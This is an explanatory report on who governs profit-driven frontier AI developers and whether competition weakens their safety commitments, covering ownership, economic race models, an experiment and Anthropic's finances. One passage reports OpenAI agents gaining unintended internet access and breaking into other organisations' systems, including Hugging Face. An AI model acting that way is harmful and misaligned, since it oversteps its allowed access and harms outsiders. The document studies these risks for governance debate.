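# Who is responsible for governing AI built for profit, and whether competition undermines safety commitments

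## Who builds frontier AI, who pays for it and who could oversee it

A small number of companies build the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. This costs many billions of dollars in computing and salaries, so nearly every frontier developer sells products, raises money from investors or belongs to a larger company that does both. These companies also say their technology could do great harm, and they have publicly promised to limit that harm. Developers, critics, investors and officials disagree about whether companies that need this much money can keep such promises, and about who should make sure they do.

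In September 2026, the heads of several rival companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, said within days of each other that AI development needs to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed the obstacles to a slowdown: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Donald Trump.

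### The developers and their owners

As of December 2026 the main frontier developers are these:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit and now runs its business through a for-profit company. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints that company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In October 2025 the Foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, and later fundraising has diluted both stakes. Besides its customers, private investors pay for the work: they put in $40 billion in March 2025 and $122 billion a year later, by the count in Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Rethinking Its $1.4 Trillion Valuation Before IPO*.
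- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while an independent trust elects a majority of the board.
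- Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company that can pay for AI research out of its advertising and cloud-computing revenue.
- Meta, the listed owner of Facebook and Instagram, also pays for AI largely out of advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes.
- SpaceX Super Intelligence, the maker of the Grok chatbot, was an independent company called xAI until Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026. SpaceX is now listed, and Musk controls about 82% of its votes, according to Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026). The group's profits come from its satellite internet service.
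- DeepSeek, in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still owns 67.4% of it after a funding round of about 100 billion yuan, as Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) reported. State-owned money made up 27% of the company's second funding round, by the account in BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*

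Alibaba, a listed e-commerce and cloud company, and Moonshot AI, a start-up funded by Alibaba and other investors, are two other important Chinese developers. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models but have so far mattered more for the funding and computing power they provide.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. The others are ordinary companies.

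These companies compete hard for customers and staff, but they also own parts of one another and sell to one another. Amazon and Google together hold 28.4% of Anthropic in non-voting shares, and both rent computing power to it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. So when Anthropic wins a customer, Google loses business as a competitor but gains as a shareholder and supplier. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports from the prospectus that Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years to use a data center in Tennessee. Ties like these complicate any hope that rivals or investors will restrain a developer.

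### What a safety commitment is

A safety commitment is a public promise by a developer to test, restrict, delay or disclose something to reduce harm. Amodei made one in September 2026, when he promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops so they could watch how staff handle safety from day to day. Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

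That promise is fairly easy to check, because it depends on whether the evaluators have badges and laptops. Two months later, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a larger promise. He said Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. It is much harder to hold anyone to this promise, because Anthropic itself decides how much confidence is enough. If the company released a model quickly, an outsider could not tell whether it had broken its word or had become confident quickly.

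Many safety commitments are part of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which safeguards each model capability requires. For instance, a framework might prohibit the sale of a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon until certain protections are in place. The developer can usually change its own framework.

### Why much of the harm falls on other people

The commitments address roughly three kinds of danger. The first is misuse, where someone uses a model to attack a computer network or make a weapon. The second is accidents. In mid-2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) gained internet access that the company had not intended them to have, and broke into the systems of other organizations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The third and most contested is loss of control, the fear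 that a very capable system could act against its makers' wishes in ways nobody can correct or stop.

In each case many of the victims would be strangers to the developer. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run those agents. Economists call this an externality, a cost that an actor's decision imposes on others and that the actor does not pay.

Pollution is the textbook example of why good intentions may not be enough. Suppose ten dye factories stand along a river. Each could clean its waste water for $1 million a year, which would spare the towns downstream $3 million a year in damage. If all ten did so, the towns would gain $30 million a year at a cost to the factories of $10 million. But each factory makes a profit of only $500,000 a year, so one that cleans its water alone has to run at a loss or raise its prices. If it raises them, buyers, who see no difference in the dye,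 switch to the other nine. Those nine then make more dye and dump more waste, so pollution falls by less than a tenth, and the factory that cleaned its water may close.

The market delivers less clean water than the managers and the towns want, even if none of the ten managers is greedy and all of them fish in that river. A firm that pays for cleaner water gets little of the benefit and loses business to firms that do not pay. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every firm, removes this disadvantage because all ten then carry the same extra cost and none can undercut another by dumping.

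AI differs from dye in that developers bear part of the harm from a disaster themselves. Customers leave a company whose products go wrong, victims sue, and the founders live in the same world as everyone else. Some safety work is therefore in a company's own interest, and the harms are only partly externalities. But a company can't pay more in damages than its assets and insurance cover, and the rest would fall on victims or taxpayers. Anthropic warned investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that it could not get insurance for them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

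Some of AI's benefits also go to outsiders. Amodei has spoken of losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and he expects AI to speed up medical research. If he is right, a delay would also harm people who had no say in it. The idea of an externality explains why a developer acting in its own interest may make the wrong choice for society, but not how much caution would be right.

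Competition does not always produce danger. In the Associated Press report that ABC News republished, Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested judging success in AI the way people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and don't crash. Airlines compete fiercely, and crashes are very rare. But most of the people who die in an airline crash are the airline's own customers, everyone hears about it, and regulators hold every carrier to the same rules. With AI, the victim may never have used the product, and a failure may be hard to trace to one model. The comparison gives some reason to hope that an industry can be both competitive and safe, but it also suggests that airlines needed a lot of regulation and public scrutiny to become so.

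### Who could do the overseeing

Managers choose what to train and when to release it. In theory, the head of any leading AI start-up could slow its work tomorrow. A board of directors oversees the managers and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its owners.

A board's ability to check a founder depends on who chooses the directors. Stock exchanges generally require a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent of the company, but they exempt a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has most of the votes for the board. SpaceX, Meta and Anthropic all qualify for the exemption, though *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026) notes that Meta has kept a majority of independent directors.

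Investors can vote, sell their shares or decline to buy. Votes have little effect where a founder or a trust controls the board, but declining to buy can put more pressure on a company. OpenAI lowered the sum it was seeking and its target valuation in late 2026 after investors showed less interest than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Those investors were worried about returns, however, so their reluctance doesn't show that they would withhold money over safety.

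Employees know more than any outsider and are hard to replace. They can object, refuse a task or resign publicly. The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 came after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned about the threat AI poses to humanity.

Rival companies could also restrain one another by agreeing on a common rule, although antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Outside evaluators, who are independent of the developer, test its models or check its safeguards. They can find problems that insiders miss or would rather not report, but unless a law gives them a right to access, they see only what the developer lets them see.

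Governments can compel companies to act, which nobody else on this list can do without their help. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it completed its restructuring in 2025. Governments also have aims besides oversight. The White House, for example, does not want the United States to lose its lead over China. Courts can order a company to pay for harm or to stop what it is doing, but only if somebody brings a case in time. Musk sued OpenAI over its turn toward profit and lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had waited too long.

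International bodies could reach developers in both the United States and China if both governments agreed to let them. Amodei thinks the most feasible part of such an agreement would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expects it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

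### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The first question, whether competition weakens safety commitments, is factual, and evidence can answer it at least in part. Researchers can check whether developers shorten their tests when a rival is about to release a model, whether they rewrite promises after falling behind, and whether they would have done the same without a rival. The last is difficult to determine because a company may also drop a promise for the good reason that it was a poor one.

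The other question is who should act, and who should answer for failure. A person is responsible for a harm if they ought to prevent it or can rightly be blamed for it. They are accountable if they have to answer to someone who can demand an explanation and impose consequences. A person can be responsible without being accountable. On almost any view, Musk bears some responsibility for what SpaceX's AI division releases, but the other shareholders together could not outvote him, so only a regulator, a court or his customers could hold him to account. Liability is narrower than either responsibility or accountability, because it covers only a legal obligation to pay for harm one has caused.

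Even if research proved that competition weakens safety commitments, people could still disagree about who is responsible. Some would say that developers are not much to blame, since any company in their place would do the same, and that governments have to act. Others would blame developers heavily for joining the competition when they knew what it would do to their promises, or would hold the investors who funded it responsible. These disagreements are about whether competitive pressure excuses a company and whether the power to stop a harm brings a duty to stop it, which studies of release dates can't settle.

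If competition had no effect on safety commitments, companies that broke them couldn't use it as an excuse. But that wouldn't mean governments could leave AI governance to companies, because even a developer with no rivals could put strangers at risk.

It makes little sense to blame someone for failing to do what they could not have done. If cleaning its waste water would have closed a dye works within the year and left the river no cleaner, the manager is less to blame than if cleaning would only have reduced its profits. Much of the argument about AI companies is about which of these two positions they are in. Even a manager with no choice about the waste water could have told the towns what was in it, or asked the legislature for a rule.

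## How competition changes a developer's choice between speed and safety

An AI developer makes many smaller choices than the single one the dye factories faced, which was whether to clean their waste water. It decides whether to test a model for another month or sell it now, and how much computing power to give its safety researchers, all while watching its rivals. "Race dynamics" usually refers to a situation in which each developer moves faster than it would if its rivals also slowed down.

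Researchers have mostly studied race dynamics with mathematical models, because nobody can run the AI industry both with and without competition and compare the results. A model can show what sensible companies would do if certain assumptions were true. How well its results apply to real companies depends largely on whether those assumptions are true.

### A race that a careless team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that researchers still dispute in later papers. The paper first appeared as a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, then in a journal in 2016.

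In one model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

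The teams also care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind losing to a rival when e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All n teams have chosen the same safety level, and one of them thinks about cutting it by a tiny amount, ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now has a more dangerous AI, which costs it ε/n. It keeps cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

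s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ is at least en.

Adding teams therefore reduces safety. If μ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A careful team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it gives up less by being careless. If enmity falls to 0.5, the two teams choose complete safety. A higher μ also increases safety, because skill then counts for more and corner-cutting for less.

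Armstrong and his co-authors did not expect what happened when they gave the teams more information. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak can only win by taking risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. However, when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats a large field. When both enmity and μ are low, it can also be safer for every team to know all teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

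The harmful effect of information about rivals' positions depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, let luck decide part of the outcome. They found that rivals cut fewer corners when they learn they are far apart, because doing so would hardly change the result, and more when they learn they are close. If a tiny lead nearly guarantees victory, the harm outweighs the benefit, as in the older model, but in a less decisive race, making the information public usually makes everyone safer.

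An evaluator who publishes each company's progress could ease or intensify the race, depending on how much a small lead is worth. A small lead may not be worth much if customers switch easily to whichever model is best that month.

Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm, which made the race in their model more dangerous. Trailing teams take more risks than leaders, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' safety work.

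### What a month's delay has to buy

The teams in these models choose how careful to be, while the developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) choose how fast to go. The paper, by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. If it uses less, it reaches the more advanced AI later, and safety researchers have more time to learn how to control each new level of capability.

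Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred already. Adding a hazard of 1% a month over a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which means a probability of catastrophe of about 11%.

Suppose three evenly matched developers each own a business worth $100 billion, and whichever ends up leading the market will gain another $300 billion. Each has a one-in-three chance of that gain, which is worth $100 billion on average, so each has $200 billion at stake. A catastrophe caused by any of them would wipe out all three stakes. Now suppose one developer considers taking a month longer.

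1. *It has to wait for its money.* Gan sets the discount rate, r, at 0.25% a month. On $200 billion, that is $0.5 billion.
2. *It is less likely to win the prize.* A number called κ measures how much a head start matters, and each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ (here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. From a level start, a month's delay lowers the developer's chance of the prize by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. That costs it $5 billion, or 2.5% of its stake. For N developers, the loss as a share of the stake is κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the developers could own between them. Here π is 0.5, because the prize is $300 billion out of $600 billion.
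3. *It makes a catastrophe less likely.* Let V be the cumulative hazard that would disappear if all N developers took one more month. One developer controls only its own systems, so its delay removes only V/N.

The developer accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

With three developers, the right-hand side is (3 × 0.25%) + (0.075 × 2 × 0.5) = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

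If a common rule makes all three developers take the extra month, it eliminates all of V and leaves everyone's odds of winning unchanged. The only loss is then from the delay, so the month is worth taking whenever V is at least r, which is 0.25%.

A developer in a race would delay alone for a month only if that removed at least 8.3% of cumulative hazard, 33 times the 0.25% needed to justify a joint delay. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, those reductions lower it by about two percentage points and 0.06 of a point, respectively. If a joint month's delay lowered it by one point, all three developers would vote for a rule imposing the delay, but none would delay alone.

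Each developer considers only a third of the danger it adds, and this externality accounts for 0.5 of the 8 extra percentage points. Competition for the prize accounts for the other 7.5.

Gan worked out what these hurdles would do to the whole period:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
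| They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets everyone's pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 75% and the 18 months are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and come from a worked example rather than a forecast. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then chose the value of κ that would produce that behavior. The model therefore can't be evidence that the prize drives real companies. It shows how strongly the prize would have to motivate companies for them to race that hard despite that much danger.

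The share of the danger due to competition also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes competition first, that closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each developer count all the danger it adds, competition accounts for 39% of the gap. Neither competition nor developers' failure to count all the danger they add would produce such a fast race by itself.

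When Gan assumes a lower chance of catastrophe, 25%, a racing developer demands 1.7% a month, about seven times what a common rule would require, and the rule brings the risk down to 3.8%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, developers would pass the 50% mark even without competition, because they are impatient and each counts only its own third of the danger. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that put the median estimate at 5 to 10%, though not for this particular scenario. Anyone who accepts that estimate has less reason to attribute developers' speed to competition.

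The case for delay also depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. When Gan set that progress to zero, an extra month only meant another month of living with a dangerous system, so racing developers wouldn't slow down and a common rule wouldn't require them to. People who think safety researchers can't learn much until more powerful systems exist are in effect disputing the assumed rate of progress, which game theory can't settle.

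Gan's common rule is the pace that would best serve the developers' own stakes. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to outsiders and the benefit they would get from better AI, so it does not represent the public interest.

### What one careful developer achieves

A developer can always slow down alone. In Gan's baseline, if one of the three developers adopts the pace a common rule would set, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It would fall to 6% if the rule bound all three, so slowing down alone achieves a little over a quarter of the reduction.

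An 18-point cut in the risk of catastrophe would be a large benefit to the world, if the inputs are right. But by Gan's formulas, the careful developer would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to around 1%.

Rivals might not slow down. In Gan's model, their response to a small act of restraint depends on how the prize compares with the business each developer keeps anyway. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times the size of that business and speed up if it is less. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly three times the size.

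*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is more hopeful. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convince the others that it will go slowly and invest in safety, the others should slow down too, according to an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. The commitment has to be credible, because rivals have no reason to respond to a promise that a company can drop next quarter.

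More safety work also achieves less than it seems to if nothing limits speed. In a model, Gan raised the share of computing power that every developer spent on safety from 5% to 25%. Developers responded to the safer conditions by racing harder, and raised research from 50% of their computing power to 75%, the most the model then allowed. The risk still fell, from 75% to 54%, but with a common rule on speed as well, it would have fallen to 4%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

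### Fewer rivals, or rivals who share everything

Having fewer competitors might make AI development safer. In Gan's model, the hurdle for accepting a month's delay rises from 5.0% with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting the industry into more firms makes it faster and more dangerous.

The two models reach this result differently. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors keep the industry's total resources fixed, so a new firm takes its resources from the existing ones, and a larger share of the total goes into speed. In Gan's model, new firms bring their own computing power. If each also brings its own fixed amount of danger, each developer may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

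Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the number of firms passes a certain point, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about a technology while spending billions on building it, and why that executive would ask for a rule that applies to every firm. But a company might also ask for such a rule to keep out smaller rivals, and the request would sound the same.

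This result is not enough to conclude that regulators should let AI companies merge. Gan's model has no prices or customers, so we can't use it to compare the benefits of a safer race with the usual harms of monopoly. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are only a few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can then afford both speed and safety.

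Gan found one other way to end the race, and it needs no limit on speed. If every developer immediately published all its discoveries about capabilities, they would all work from the same frontier, and research would no longer improve a developer's odds of winning. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems, so each would bear its full share of the danger it created. Both reasons to race would disappear, and the hurdle would fall to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule.

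This is consistent with the older warning about information, because the teams Armstrong describes learn who is ahead, while the developers Gan describes give each other the means to catch up.

Real companies are unlikely to publish all their research immediately, however. If they publish after a delay, the discoverer keeps its lead until then. If they hold some research back, the race resumes over that research. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the papers too, and treats catastrophe as a loss of control, not as misuse. Publishing everything a laboratory knows about building powerful systems would help people who want to make weapons, and the model does not include that harm.

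### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think developers can't stop often call the race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. If AI companies are in that position, asking them to hold back is useless, and only an outside authority can help.

Critics object that a catastrophe would also destroy the winner. Someone who races alone and "wins" may get nothing, so racing isn't always the better choice. Take two companies that can each race or stop. Winning is worth 10 to a company, losing to the rival costs it 10, and a catastrophe costs each of them 90. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Suppose that the risk is the same whether one company races or both do. A company can then expect the following:

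| What the two companies do | If the risk of catastrophe is 5% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| It races, its rival stops | 5 | −10 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| It stops, its rival races | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The company does better by racing whether its rival stops (a payoff of 5 rather than 0) or races (−4.5 rather than −14). At 20% it isn't one, because the company prefers to stop if its rival stops. With these numbers, the change comes at a risk of 10%. That threshold is lower when a catastrophe is worse relative to the value of winning.

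The objection is sound but less reassuring than it may seem. Even at a 20% risk, a company whose rival races still does better by racing, because it faces the danger either way and might at least win. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Stopping together and racing together are both stable outcomes, so each company needs to be confident that the other will stop.

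Competing companies also need to agree about the danger, because one confident company can keep a cautious industry racing. If one company believes the risk is 5% and another believes it is 20%, the optimist races whatever its rival does. The pessimist knows this and races too, though it would have stopped if its rival had shared its fears.

Developers' public statements fit the stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers are weak evidence for a stag hunt, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also want everyone to stop, and would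 say so, but would keep racing.

Models of races between countries give similarly conflicting results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a two-player model in which self-interest could lead rival states to a moratorium. A model by RAND, an American research institute, suggests that states' incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

### When rivals slow down without a rule

Even if two companies would both rather stop together, one of them has to go first. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two profit-seeking firms would pace AI development without a government forcing them to. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

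In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, g, slower than the firms can develop AI. A firm can race at full speed, pause, or keep its AI level with safety knowledge. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β.

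Whether firms race or pace depends on how the hazard of racing compares with the extra profit growth it brings. If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1−g)(α−β). If the hazard is lower than that, racing pays even when both do it, and pacing can't last. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1−g)α of growth. If the hazard is higher than that, a firm in the lead would rather slow down even if its rival never does, so all-out racing can't last. Between the two values, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

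One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is set at 0.9. From a level start, two firms that pace together earn about 16% more over the long run than two that race. But a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing from the start. That small loss is enough to keep both firms in the worse outcome.

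The apparent conflict between this result and Gan's comes from whether developers can react to each other. In Gan's model, each developer chooses a speed once and sticks to it, and a voluntary pledge to go slowly fails because each gains by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and react, so a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to follow, and that threat can keep both from speeding up.

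The threat only works if the rival finds out in time. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a company could race in secret for months. When Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay, pacing at intermediate hazard survives only if the delay is short enough. Pacing fails at low hazard even with complete openness, but can hold at high hazard however long the delay. They suggest that an evaluator inside the company who can report on unreleased models would in effect shorten the delay. Amodei's promise of badges and laptops for outside evaluators could therefore help slow a race as well as catch unsafe practices, if rivals learn what the evaluators see.

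More openness isn't always better. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, stopping is permanent, and each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. With too little trust, both firms race until a disaster occurs. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse. Each firm would like to be the second to stop, because it gets a little further ahead while it waits, and it loses little by waiting if it can quickly detect what its rival does. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

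These results apply to two firms that know how dangerous the technology is. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate which of the three ranges the real industry is in. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to guess, and so would anyone who claims that no rule is needed.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

Models assume that players calculate. *To regulate or not* tested what people do in a race by having them play one for money. The game was developed from an older model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019).

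In the older model, careless developers work s times as fast as careful ones but lose everything with some probability. In a short race where s is 1.5, everyone does better when all are careless if that risk is below 1 − 1/s, or 33%. Above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, careful players come out ahead and others copy them. Carelessness spreads and leaves everyone worse off only when the risk is between those two values. Han and his colleagues concluded that regulation would help in that middle range, would change nothing above it and could do harm below it.

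Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 were included in the main analysis. Each played a technology company racing against one other person. In every round, each player chose either "safe", which moved them one step forward, or "unsafe", which moved them a step and a half and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

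A winner who had always played unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the group. A winner who had played unsafe half the time ran half that risk, and losers ran no risk.

The main predictions the researchers had registered in advance were wrong. They expected people facing a 90% maximum risk to play safe more often than people facing 60%, but both groups played unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, and it didn't. They later added a group facing a 10% maximum risk, which played unsafe more often, at 64%.

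The payoffs may explain part of this. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always play safe each earn 59 units. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and runs a risk of less than 7%, for expected earnings of about 103 units. Raising the maximum risk to 90% only lowers that to about 99, so the most tempting move in the game had nearly the same expected earnings in both groups.

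Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In the simpler of their regressions, a player whose rival had just played unsafe had more than twice the odds of playing unsafe in the next round. The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other. Even the effect of the rival's move narrowly missed significance in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered (p = 0.057).

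The pattern matches the behavior of Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which race when their rivals race, and it is plausible for real companies. But the experiment can't show that competition made players less careful, because every player had a rival. Players who took risks also endangered only themselves, while a frontier developer that neglects safety endangers other people too and has far more than £2 to gain.

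## How the need for revenue affects research and release decisions

Frontier developers compete for far more than the £2 in that experiment. The sums at stake for Anthropic became public in October and November 2026, when the company had to publish its accounts to sell shares. These sums help explain why it is hard to delay a release, although both Anthropic and OpenAI held some models back in 2026.

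### Bills that arrive whether or not a model is ready

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the previous three, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The net loss was $23.29 billion, but that includes accounting charges on bonds that convert into shares. Those charges grow when the company's value rises, so the net loss is a poor measure of whether the business covers its costs.

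The computing contracts matter more. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion is due within a year, and a total of $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the first year's contracts will cost, and it also has to pay salaries. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the contracts will cost an average of $116 billion a year.

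Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud-computing agreements. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic will pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage". SpaceX's prospectus put Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month. They should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

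Customers mostly pay for what they use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic told investors it could run short of cash and face a higher risk of default if it grows more slowly than it expects.

Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion. Together these would cover about three years of computing contracts at the first year's rate, so it doesn't need to release a model next month to pay its suppliers. But it does need revenue to keep growing for years, or investors who believe that it will, and both depend on a steady supply of better models.

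Anthropic chose to sign for this much computing power. It told investors that it competes for computing power with much richer companies and may be unable to train competitive models if it can't get enough, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But a company that planned to slow down could have ordered less. The commitment makes a slowdown more expensive, though Anthropic can still use the machines during one to serve existing customers or run safety research.

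### What a new model is worth

Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Older models lose value quickly. The price of processing a given amount of text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026, according to data from Morningstar, an investment research firm. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, charges half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 for a model that anyone can download.

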